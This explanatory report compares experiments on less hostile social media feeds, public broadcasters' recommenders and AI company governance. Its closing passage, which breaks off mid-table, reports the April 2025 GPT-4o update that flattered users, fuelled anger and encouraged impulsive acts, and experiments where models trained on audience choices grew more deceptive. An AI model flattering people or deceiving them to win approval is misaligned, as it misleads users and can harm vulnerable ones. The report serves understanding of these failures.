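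People who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party's supporters on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 points. But opposite changes to the feed had opposite effects of similar size, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Ratings of anger during the week also moved by about five points in each direction, though the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

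The researchers found no significant change in time spent, daily sessions, posting, likes or reshares. This is only weak evidence that changing the feed doesn't reduce engagement, because the groups were small and participants had been told to use X every day. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in their control group. That gap of more than a third could be chance, but a company would want to know whether it was real.

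### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They held a contest for new ranking designs, took three of the entries and added two designs of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their extension changed the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people in five groups, while a sixth group kept the platforms' own rankings. The study covers 9,386 people. The five designs were:

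- **Bridging:** move up posts and comments that show qualities such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity.
- **Bridging minus toxicity:** do the same, but also move down insults, threats, moral outrage and the like.
- **Surprising posts:** replace the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defy stereotypes, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- **Approval from both sides:** replace political posts with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
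- **Added news:** insert posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed.

The table gives changes in affective polarization and reported experience in standard deviations, and changes in use in minutes per day. A dagger marks results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
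|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Bridging minus toxicity | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† | −0.22† |
| Surprising posts | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† | −0.14 |
| Approval from both sides | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† | +0.01 |
| Added news | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five, pooled | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† | −0.20† |

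The pooled fall in polarization is small, with a margin of error that ranges from almost nothing to about 0.05. The measure combines ratings of the two parties with questions about having friends in each. The gap in ratings alone narrowed by 1.5 points, just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. A narrowing of that size would reverse about two and a half years of growth in the American gap.

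Stray and colleagues consider this similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi and colleagues found. But the 2.1 points measure only increased warmth towards the other party, while about half of the change in the larger study came from people cooling towards their own party.

The result also conflicts less than it seems to with Meta's 2020 experiments, which could easily have missed an effect this small.

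Most other outcomes did not change detectably, including support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for it, empathy with opponents and well-being. Even people who got extra news did no better on questions about the news. However, trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

Users reported slightly worse experiences. The survey asked whether they had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful, had a negative experience or seen something "bad for the world". Most of the decline came from the groups with surprising posts and added news. Stray and colleagues suggest that posts from accounts people don't follow may have displaced ones they valued. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking for approval from both sides also added such posts, without a detectable decline. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog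 post on the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the team had little chance to test the designs on users first, and that more news about the other party may simply be depressing.

Participants averaged about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, counting only desktop use. The pooled changes were therefore 7% less time on Facebook, 11% more on X and 11% less on Reddit. Total time fell by about 2%, which is not quite statistically significant. The team says it doesn't know why the platforms differ.

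These pooled times need some caution because they almost exactly match the combined results for the two bridging rankings, so the other three designs seem to have contributed almost nothing. A simple average of all five designs gives a fall of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and a rise of only 0.13 minutes on X. The ranking for approval from both sides reduced time on X by about 17%, so whether a kinder feed increases use of X depends heavily on the design.

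Bridging minus toxicity seems to offer the best trade-off. It reduced polarization by more than the average, with no detectable effect on reported experience or total time. But its effect on polarization was not distinguishable from that of plain bridging, so its apparent advantage may be due to chance.

The sample is unusual. The team screened more than 250,000 people, of whom about 17,000 installed the extension and only 3,739 answered the last survey. People dropped out at similar rates in every group, which helps keep the groups comparable, but those who keep an unfamiliar extension for months may differ from other users. About 62% were Democrats or leaned that way, and the recruits did at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer. The extension couldn't record phone use, so if a changed feed led someone to switch from the Facebook website to the app, the study would overstate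 how much time Facebook lost.

### A redesigned feed on Bluesky

Bluesky allows outside rankings, so William Brady and colleagues could test a complete feed there without an extension. Their study, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (2026), is the Bluesky experiment mentioned earlier, and it ran for eight weeks around the 2024 election. Besides the engagement-based and chronological feeds, the researchers built one that demoted toxic posts and people who post extremely often, and favoured constructive dialogue.

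According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), moral outrage after the election was nearly 80% more common in the engagement-based feed than in the chronological one. People with the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. The redesigned feed contained about 6 to 7% less moral, emotional and partisan content than the engagement-based one. Its users judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts, but the feed did not significantly change their view of how much the parties dislike each other.

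After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed, although they rated the posts themselves as slightly less enjoyable. The change may have upset so few people partly because most rarely or never engaged with toxic posts. Brady and colleagues found that only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with any, and the top 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement.

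The experiment can't show whether a company would lose users, because participants had to log in twice a day and interact with something at least three times a week. In the published reviews of Brady's original plan, which had a similar rule, one referee asked what would stop people from logging in twice, liking the first post and leaving. Participants reported in the enjoyment survey whether they intended to keep using Bluesky afterwards, but their answers are much weaker evidence than a record of who came back.

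### What hiding toxic posts costs

The clearest evidence that alternatives can reduce engagement comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, and installed a browser extension that covered Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid from half of them any text that about three in ten readers would call toxic, including comments and replies. This removed 7% of what they would have seen.

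Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day. People also saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. At 2022 advertising prices, the lost Facebook ads were worth about 1.5 cents per user per day, or $1.5 million a day for a company with 100 million such users.

Some of that time went to competitors, as participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, mainly social media where the extension hid nothing. A company that hides toxic posts when its rivals don't may therefore lose more engagement than it would if they all did, and some of its users will find toxic posts elsewhere.

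The treatment also made people's own posts and comments less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefits other users, including those whose feeds haven't changed, so comparing the two groups understates the total benefit.

Users who spend less time on a site aren't necessarily worse off. In a follow-up survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Yet there were signs that people wanted more money to read hateful posts again than similar neutral ones, though posts that merely contained swearing showed no such difference. Some of the lost time may therefore resemble the potato chips in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. The company loses the advertising revenue either way, and the May 2026 version of the paper by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still concludes that platforms face a trade-off.

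A much larger study found no such loss of engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The first filtered comments that users had reported, while the second used a classifier to filter both posts and comments. People saw less offensive content but behaved much as before. This is reassuring for a company worried about losing visits, but disappointing for anyone who hoped that a politer feed would draw more people into the conversation or make them politer.

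At the other extreme, an experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India showed some of them random posts instead of ranked ones (Kalra, 2025). The next table compares this with three changes that were more selective. Each study measured harmful content in its own way, so only large differences between rows mean much.

| Change to the feed | Exposure to harmful content | Time or overall use |
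|---|---|---|
| Random posts, India | Toxic posts down 27% | Down 35% |
| Chronological order, Facebook in 2020 | Uncivil posts down by almost half | Down 20% |
| Toxic text hidden, Facebook | Average toxicity down 73% across three platforms | Down 9% |
| Hostile posts moved down, X | Hostile posts down 91% | No detectable change |

A random feed removes some hateful posts, but it also ignores people's interests, such as whether they prefer cricket or cooking, and this probably causes most of the drop in use. A company that wants less hostility should therefore target hostile posts directly. The drop in use from switching off a whole ranking system is a poor estimate of the drop this would cause.

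### Losses that disappear with time

The effect on engagement also changes over time. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, viewing fell at first, but the loss had reversed within three months. When Facebook used fewer quality terms for some users, their activity rose at first, but the gain later turned into a loss. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users initially saw only about 0.4% more posts, and that the terms against clickbait and ad-filled pages mattered most.

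Clickbait can increase clicks immediately but gradually drive people away as they learn that visits waste their time. Suppose demoting it cuts use per person by 0.5% but increases the number of users by 0.1% each month. Total use would stay below its old level for five months and exceed it from the sixth.

But both companies were removing junk, and reducing hostile political content may affect engagement differently. Nobody has published long-run results for Facebook's "bad for the world" demotion, which reduced sessions in the short run. The best evidence on political content is the six-month experiment by Stray and colleagues. They think six months was long enough to capture lasting effects, since industry experience suggests users take about three months to adjust to a new ranking. However, their figures average over the whole period, so they don't show whether the loss of time on Facebook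 was growing or shrinking by the end.

### When the recommender learns from the change

A ranking system keeps learning from what users do, including how they respond to attempts to improve it. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to stop watching late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep.

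Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%. Use remained higher for weeks after the platform had withdrawn the boost. Luo and colleagues explain this in three steps:

1. Before the campaign, the system rarely showed celebrity videos to some users, so it had little chance to discover that they liked them.
2. The campaign put such videos in their feeds, and they watched.
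3. The system learned from this and went on recommending related videos after the sleep reminders had gone.

The same could happen with politics. If a platform inserts respectful debates about immigration and a user watches them all, the system may learn that she likes respectful debate, or only that she is interested in immigration. In the second case, it may then show her whatever immigration content gets the most replies.

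Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues checked for this kind of adaptation. The posts that platforms selected for treated users, including those the extension then hid, were on average exactly as toxic as the control group's, so the platforms' systems had not noticeably adjusted within six weeks. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team has not yet analysed the text of the 196 million items it collected. That analysis could show whether the systems adjusted over six months.

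### Why both goals can sometimes improve

The sleep campaign also shows that a platform can fail to maximise even its own usage. The videos that kept people watching had been available all along, and the company discovered by accident that people wanted them.

Companies also have trouble finding the best weights deliberately. A full ranking system often has hundreds of terms. Cunningham and colleagues explain that measuring how each affects retention would take many large, long experiments, so companies can test only a few combinations. Companies can also look for patterns in past data, but differences between heavy and light users distort the results. A platform may therefore be well inside the Pareto frontier, with room to improve on both goals.

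Stray and colleagues take the extra time on X as a sign that this happens in practice. The evidence is suggestive, but time on a desktop computer is not the same as retention or revenue. The study also used a single measure of polarization for each person rather than a separate one for each platform, so it can't show that the changes on X reduced polarization. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the changes began, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 standard deviations and was no longer statistically significant. This is a hint that X mattered, but the remaining sample was only about half as large.

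Even when a company can improve its feed without reducing engagement, it may reach a point where further improvement does reduce engagement. In this invented example, a company has worked out how daily use would change with the share of hostile posts in its feed.

| Hostile posts per 100 | Daily use (today = 100) |
|---|---|
| 10 (today) | 100 |
| 8 | 101.1 |
| 6 | 101.5 |
| 4 | 101.1 |
| 2 | 100 |
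| 0 | 98.1 |

Cutting hostile posts from 10 to 6 helps everyone. Below 6 the company is on the frontier, and each further cut lowers engagement by more than the last. A company that went straight from 10 to 2 would notice no loss of engagement, but one that stopped at 6 and later considered going to 2 would see a loss of 1.5% and probably refuse, although the final feed would be the same.

X's former head of product said in 2026 that the company had greatly reduced ragebait by changing how it weighted replies. If so, X may already have made some of the improvements that don't reduce engagement, and a repeat of the 2024 experiments might find less room to both increase use and reduce polarization.

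Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, simulated which posts by Italian politicians and news outlets each Twitter user sees and which of these the user then retweets, using a model fitted to data from 2018 to 2022. In the model, a chronological feed made people retweet a wider range of sources and made the audiences of different camps overlap more, but it reduced the number of retweets. The researchers then searched for a ranking that would increase all three. The one they found achieved only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains in variety and overlap.

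That fraction is specific to the model, which counts retweets instead of return visits and assumes that politicians and outlets keep posting the same things. On a real platform, a new ranking would change what people post. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their experiment did, because it would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new incentives. If people who post for reach learned to make civil posts more interesting, the company would also lose less engagement by promoting those posts.

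None of the experiments could test this, since each changed the feeds of too few people to affect what anyone else posted. Some of Stray's team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, which would let anyone use feeds of this kind on a live network. It should show whether people keep using such feeds without being paid, though those who choose one will probably already have wanted less hostility.

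## Do organisations with a public mission or different owners optimise differently?

The experiments so far changed a feed but not the organisation that runs it. Public broadcasters have a legal duty to inform people and no shareholders. If platforms optimise for clicks because of their shareholders and advertisers, broadcasters should rank content differently. Several have published enough about their recommenders for outsiders to check this. Some AI companies have instead tried to protect a mission through their legal structure.

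### Editors' scores at Swedish Radio

Swedish Radio, the national public broadcaster, puts its mission directly into the ranking formula. Zachrison (2020), in *This Swedish Radio algorithm gets reporters out in society*, describes the system, which 26 local newsrooms began using that September to order stories on their websites and in the app. Before publication, an editor rates each story on:

- its importance as news, from "light" to "extraordinary"
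- how well it meets public-service values, for example by covering a neglected area, including the people affected or reporting from the scene
- how long it will stay relevant

The system turns these ratings into a score, which starts to fall as soon as the story is published. A major story might start at 25 points and lead the list, then drop below a newer, average one within a couple of hours. If scores fall by 4 points an hour, a story that earns 4 extra points for its public-service values stays ahead of an otherwise equal story published up to an hour later.

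Rolandsson (2023) points out in the dissertation *Playlist journalism* that most commercial media automate their news flow with data on what audiences do, while Swedish Radio uses its editors' ratings. But at first the local editors rated most stories "standard". If every story gets the same ratings, Swedish Radio's formula just puts the newest first.

The clearest effects were on the journalists. Zachrison reports that the system got them out of the office more. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), based on fieldwork at the broadcaster from 2018 to 2023, also found less desk-bound reporting. It attributes the system's main effects on the organisation to the rating categories rather than the automatic sorting. Reporters learned what was rated highly and did more of it. Polish parties had responded to Facebook's formula in the same way, but the broadcaster had deliberately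 chosen what to encourage. The ratings also gave managers a steady supply of data for auditing the newsroom.

Swedish Radio's listeners don't seem to mind that it ranks stories partly by public-service values. According to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* (2024), an analysis of 32,600 clips found 30 to 40% higher listenership for stories that rated highly on both news value and public-service values. However, high ratings also move a story up the list, where more people will see it, so the figure doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the stories themselves.

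Audience size still matters a great deal at Swedish Radio. The Fix describes audience growth as the goal that guides all the broadcaster's uses of AI. Rolandsson found that managers cited distracted digital listeners as a reason to shorten stories and add appealing background sounds, which a commercial station might also do. One of the public-service criteria is that a story "conveys strong emotions", and a formula based on clicks would probably favour such stories too.

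### Variety at ZDF and ARD

ZDF, one of Germany's public broadcasters, uses recommenders for its video service. *Personalization@ZDF* (Grün, 2023) lists four public-value measures: coverage (how much of the catalogue gets recommended), novelty (how often niche programmes appear), diversity (how varied the selection is) and serendipity (how often recommendations go beyond a viewer's known interests). ZDF tracks them alongside clicks and viewing time.

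ZDF tries to improve these measures in parts of its service with an algorithm called a multi-armed bandit. It mostly shows the programmes that have done best so far, but keeps trying others to see how they perform. In one prominent spot on the site, the algorithm showed viewers about 150 different programmes a day. Grün also reports that forcing some variety into the recommendations helped ZDF's business metrics.

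ARD, Germany's largest public broadcaster, has published a comparison of five kinds of recommendation on its video service. Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Public Service Media Recommendation Trade-offs with a Light Carbon Footprint*, randomly assigned 109,318 users to the five kinds for two weeks. The simplest of the three personalised methods, "nearest neighbour", suggests programmes that tend to share viewers with those a person has already watched.

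| Recommendations | Click rate | Average share of a programme played | Coverage of catalogue | Diversity | Share from the most popular 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95% | 36.8% | 100% | 0.71 | 44.5% |
| Editors' list | 1.20% | 32.7% | 3.6% | 0.64 | 98.0% |
| Neural network | 3.60% | 44.7% | 74.4% | 0.60 | 84.2% |
| Matrix factorisation | 3.60% | 45.3% | 70.4% | 0.62 | 80.8% |
| Nearest neighbour | 3.87% | 49.7% | 78.6% | 0.59 | 79.4% |

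Among the personalised methods, nearest neighbour kept people watching longest, covered the most of the catalogue and relied least on hits. It also got the most clicks, but that lead could be due to chance. ARD would have had less engagement and less public value if it had chosen the neural network, which had performed best in tests on past data. A trade-off remains at the extreme, since random recommendations had the best public-value scores and the fewest clicks. The editors' list did badly partly because nobody updated it during the test.

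None of these measures shows whether viewers become better able to judge their government. Coverage rises by the same amount whether the system finds an audience for an old detective series or for a documentary about the courts. Broadcasters can use such loose measures because they make or commission almost everything they recommend, whereas a social media company that maximised coverage would spread every insult and hoax on its platform.

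ZDF has a broader set of measures for the whole organisation, called the ZDF-Compass. German law requires public broadcasters to set quality standards and report on them every two years. In *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, Riemann (2025) used documents and seven interviews from early 2024 to study the Compass's development. The Compass has four levels: how much people use ZDF, the quality of its programmes, their effect on viewers, and whether people accept the broadcasting fee. Managers use it to agree targets with editorial units, partly to stop units from picking whichever number has just gone up.

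Most of the measures above the first level depend on what viewers say. For example, ZDF asks whether people agree that it helps them understand the world better, but doesn't test whether their understanding improves. One interviewee called this a "brutal user perspective". ZDF had set priorities only within the first level, where watch time and reach came first. Riemann found no settled rule for weighing usage against quality or effect, so it was unclear what should happen to a programme that taught a small audience a lot.

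### Editors' approval at the BBC

In *Recommenders with values*, the team that builds the BBC's recommenders writes that no established set of metrics captures the corporation's values well enough to optimise for. Instead, editors list difficult items, such as political, legal or distressing stories, and run them through a prototype. They score the recommendations and data scientists adjust the system, repeating this until the scores reach a threshold. The recommender goes live only after its scores have stayed above the threshold for several weeks in a row. The BBC also turns some values into rules that block or demote certain content.

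After launch, the BBC's default measure of success is the click-through rate, which the team calls naive. Setting a minimum editorial score and then choosing by click-through rate can give a different result from a formula that combines the two. Suppose editors require a score of at least 4 out of 5, and three prototypes score 3.8, 4.1 and 4.8, with click-through rates of 4%, 3.5% and 3.4%. The minimum rules out the first prototype, and the second then beats the third. A combined formula could choose the third, because editors rated it much higher and its click-through rate is only 0.1 percentage points lower.

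### Small platforms and newsrooms

A few small companies have built feeds on other principles. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* describes Sparkable, a non-profit platform that uses bridging-based ranking, and Dailymotion, a video site that in 2023 announced a recommender for videos that cover topics a user likes but express a strong or different opinion. The commentary doesn't report whether either gained users or changed anyone's views.

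Small platforms also have trouble measuring shifts in their users' attitudes. Detecting a typical shift takes two groups of about 6,300 people each, which is more than a service with 10,000 users could supply even if all of them took part. The institute adds that holdout groups are a greater burden for a small company, because it needs most of its users to test features that might help it grow.

Somewhat better evidence comes from a newsroom. In two online studies with more than 1,200 users of one news organisation, a personalised recommender led people to read a more varied selection of articles than the editors' own ranking did. The researchers could also re-rank the results to steer reading towards a quality the editors valued. The studies lasted only about six weeks, which is too short to show whether such a ranking keeps readers for years.

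### Benefit corporations and mission trusts

The AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that this form lets directors pursue stockholders' financial interests together with the interests of people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly and for the long-term benefit of humanity.

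Under Delaware law the directors must balance the three, but the law doesn't set the weights, so they needn't maximise profit or give up any particular amount of it. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the balance, so members of the public who lose out cannot. In the earlier example, the directors of a benefit corporation could lawfully accept or refuse 1.5% less use in return for fewer hostile posts.

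Anthropic has added a trust that elects most of its board. The company went public in November 2026 and divides its votes among several classes of shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Shares | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Class T (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| Class F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on almost everything else, including the other directors |
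| Class A | The public and the co-founders, among others | At most 49.9% in total |
| Class N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's arrangements are meant to insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The four current trustees are the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, and a fifth seat is vacant.

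An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that the details were secret. Anthropic's 2026 filing has since shown that outside investors can't outvote the co-founders when the co-founders agree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The co-founders' share disappears once the number of them in the holding company has been below three for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Until then, the trust is a stronger check on investors than on the co-founders.

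At OpenAI, a non-profit has a similar role. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, agreed after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter of the company but could appoint and remove all its directors. Almost the same people sat on both boards at the time, which weakened the foundation's independence.

### From the boardroom to the ranking formula

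A trust that elects directors can affect a ranking weight or a launch test only through those directors, the chief executive, the managers who set targets and the engineers who run the tests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that platforms often tie employees' performance measures closely to engagement. If a mission-led company did the same, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that its staff would neglect whatever those measures left out, regardless of who had elected the board.

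The broadcasters have ways to carry their mission further down the organisation. Swedish Radio's editors fill in a form for every story, ZDF's managers agree targets with each unit, and the BBC's editors can hold back a launch. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation has changed a launch test or a team's targets. Good evidence would be a product that a company held back or altered because the trustees insisted, or launch criteria that differ from those of a similar company without a trust. The trust and the foundation may still matter in a rare crisis, such as a takeover bid, but that is different from supervising everyday metrics.

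Facebook's history suggests that a controlling founder can intervene in much more detailed design decisions. Zuckerberg, who holds most of Meta's votes, set a condition for changes to the reshare formula and later ordered the company to demote sensitive topics. Other investors could neither have stopped him from doing more for the public nor forced him to.

### Does competition push everyone towards the same metrics?

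Sceptics doubt that mission or ownership makes much difference, because people can switch to something more absorbing. When researchers hid toxic posts on Facebook, for example, users spent less time there and spent some of the time they saved on other sites. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) finds that public broadcasters have been losing audiences to private companies, which puts pressure on them to use recommenders too. The broadcasters also depend on those companies to reach people. In interviews with 18 staff at ARD and ZDF, described by epd medien (2022), the social media teams treated the platforms' own figures, such as viewing time and subscriber growth, as "accepted currencies".

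The broadcasters' experience supports much of this argument. All three organisations with detailed public accounts still judge themselves partly by audience size. Where they haven't decided how to weigh it against public value, audience size has an advantage because it is the easiest number to collect. Swedish Radio's announcement of its yearly public-service report, Sveriges Radio (2025), leads with its 7.4 million weekly listeners.

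A large audience can be part of a public mission. Everyone in Britain with a television licence pays for the BBC, and it has a duty to serve all of them, including those who are hard to please, so it has a reason to count how many people it reaches rather than how many hours they spend. If 100 people watch one programme for ten minutes each and ten people watch another for 100 minutes each, the total viewing time is the same. A service funded by advertising can earn as much from the second programme as from the first, but the first reaches ten times as many people.

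Competition also hasn't made all organisations rank content the same way. Swedish Radio orders its local news without predicting clicks, and the BBC holds back recommenders that its editors don't approve. Neither has published an experiment on whether its approach makes audiences better informed or more tolerant, so these cases show that a working newsroom can keep using a different formula, but not that the formula achieves its democratic purpose.

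Companies that depend on investors and customers have less protection. The Knight-Georgetown Institute considers new feed designs more promising where revenue doesn't come from ads paid for by the view or click, as with the dating app Hinge, which some users pay for. Anthropic isn't paid by the click, but Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed itself to spending about $800 billion on computing power, and it has to earn that money. Some suppliers have also become investors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the chipmaker Broadcom, which provides computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its competitors don't, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The trust can't change this by electing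 different directors, because they would face the same competitors.

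## Do AI chatbots face the same conflict?

Company metrics can also shape AI chatbots, even though chatbots write their own answers instead of ranking other people's posts. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings and choose between versions partly by how people use them. In April 2025, this process led OpenAI to release a version of ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew it within days.

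### How a chatbot acquires a company metric

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains its chatbot models. Engineers start with a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it.

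Each signal has a weight, so the total works much like the objective used to rank a feed. Unlike a feed's weights, which only reorder existing posts, a chatbot's weights change what the model tends to write. Nobody can determine them by examining the finished product.

OpenAI then runs automated tests and safety checks on each candidate version and has in-house experts try it out. A promising version goes to a small number of users in a live test. The company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. OpenAI therefore uses user metrics both to train a model and to help decide whether to launch it.

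### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

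In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for its opinion of a bad business plan. The main signal scores a candid answer 0.9 and a flattering one 0.6, but 30% of users would give the candid answer a thumbs-up, compared with 80% for the flattering one.

| Reward signals | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main signal only, weight 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added, weight 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
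| Main signal cut to 0.7, no ratings | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Both changes | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Either change alone leaves the candid answer ahead, but with both, training makes flattery more common. Only tests of the combined version could have caught the problem, because separate tests of the two changes would have found nothing wrong.

At OpenAI, the automated tests showed no problem, and users in the live test liked the new version. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and didn't explicitly mention flattery. The company's rules discouraged sycophancy, its word for excessive flattery and agreement, yet no launch test measured it. Managers gave the favourable numbers more weight than a few testers' impressions.

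The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. According to OpenAI, the updated chatbot also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when live tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. The commitment to block launches resembles the BBC's rule that a recommender can't go live until editors are satisfied with it.

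The episode complicates the case for using surveys to correct click data. A thumbs-up, like a survey answer, is a stated preference, and here it made things worse. People give a thumbs-up within seconds of reading an answer, often before they can know whether the advice was good.

### Return visits as a yardstick

OpenAI's accounts mention "usage patterns" among the results of live tests but don't specify them. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives more detail, drawing on interviews with over 40 current and former employees. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI ran live tests of several versions of the update, and the version that staff called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers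 and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user.

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong responded that the company builds ChatGPT to help users reach their goals. She said it tracks return visits because they show that the chatbot is "useful enough to come back to". That is often true, since a chatbot that gives wrong answers will lose users. But people may also return for the praise, and OpenAI can't tell from the return rate which reason brought them back.

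OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This initial fix would work if people soon tired of flattery. But if flattery brings them back every day, as it apparently did in the live test, a longer test might favour it even more.

The withdrawal didn't end the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which had improved at mathematics, science and coding. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version was one of the last couple of updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained were too sycophantic. It remained in use into the summer.

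Reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how many of the crises would have happened anyway. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest ChatGPT users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though lonely or troubled people may use it more. Either way, heavy use didn't mean that users were doing well.

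In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that competition was the fiercest the company had faced. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI could block a flattering version under its new launch rules, but anything that brought people back still counted toward the company-wide goal.

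Some people wanted the old model. OpenAI set its retirement for 13 February 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported protests from remaining users. Only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still used it daily, which Fortune estimated could be about 100,000 people.

### Training models to win an audience

The GPT-4o episode is a single case in which several things changed at once. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) reports controlled experiments on what happens when a language model learns from an audience's choices. The models wrote for sellers, election candidates and people posting on social media, all of whom have reasons to use such training. The experiments did not study a chatbot's developer.

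Researchers took two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and gave each a real product description, a candidate's biography or a news article. The model wrote two versions of a sales pitch, campaign statement or post. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each gave their thoughts and picked a favourite. The researchers then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience thought of each version. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

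The table shows results for the second method, using products, candidates and articles that the models had not seen in training. A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference. The last two columns give the share of messages with false or misleading content, as judged by another language model.

| Contest | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Deceptive before | Deceptive after |
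|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
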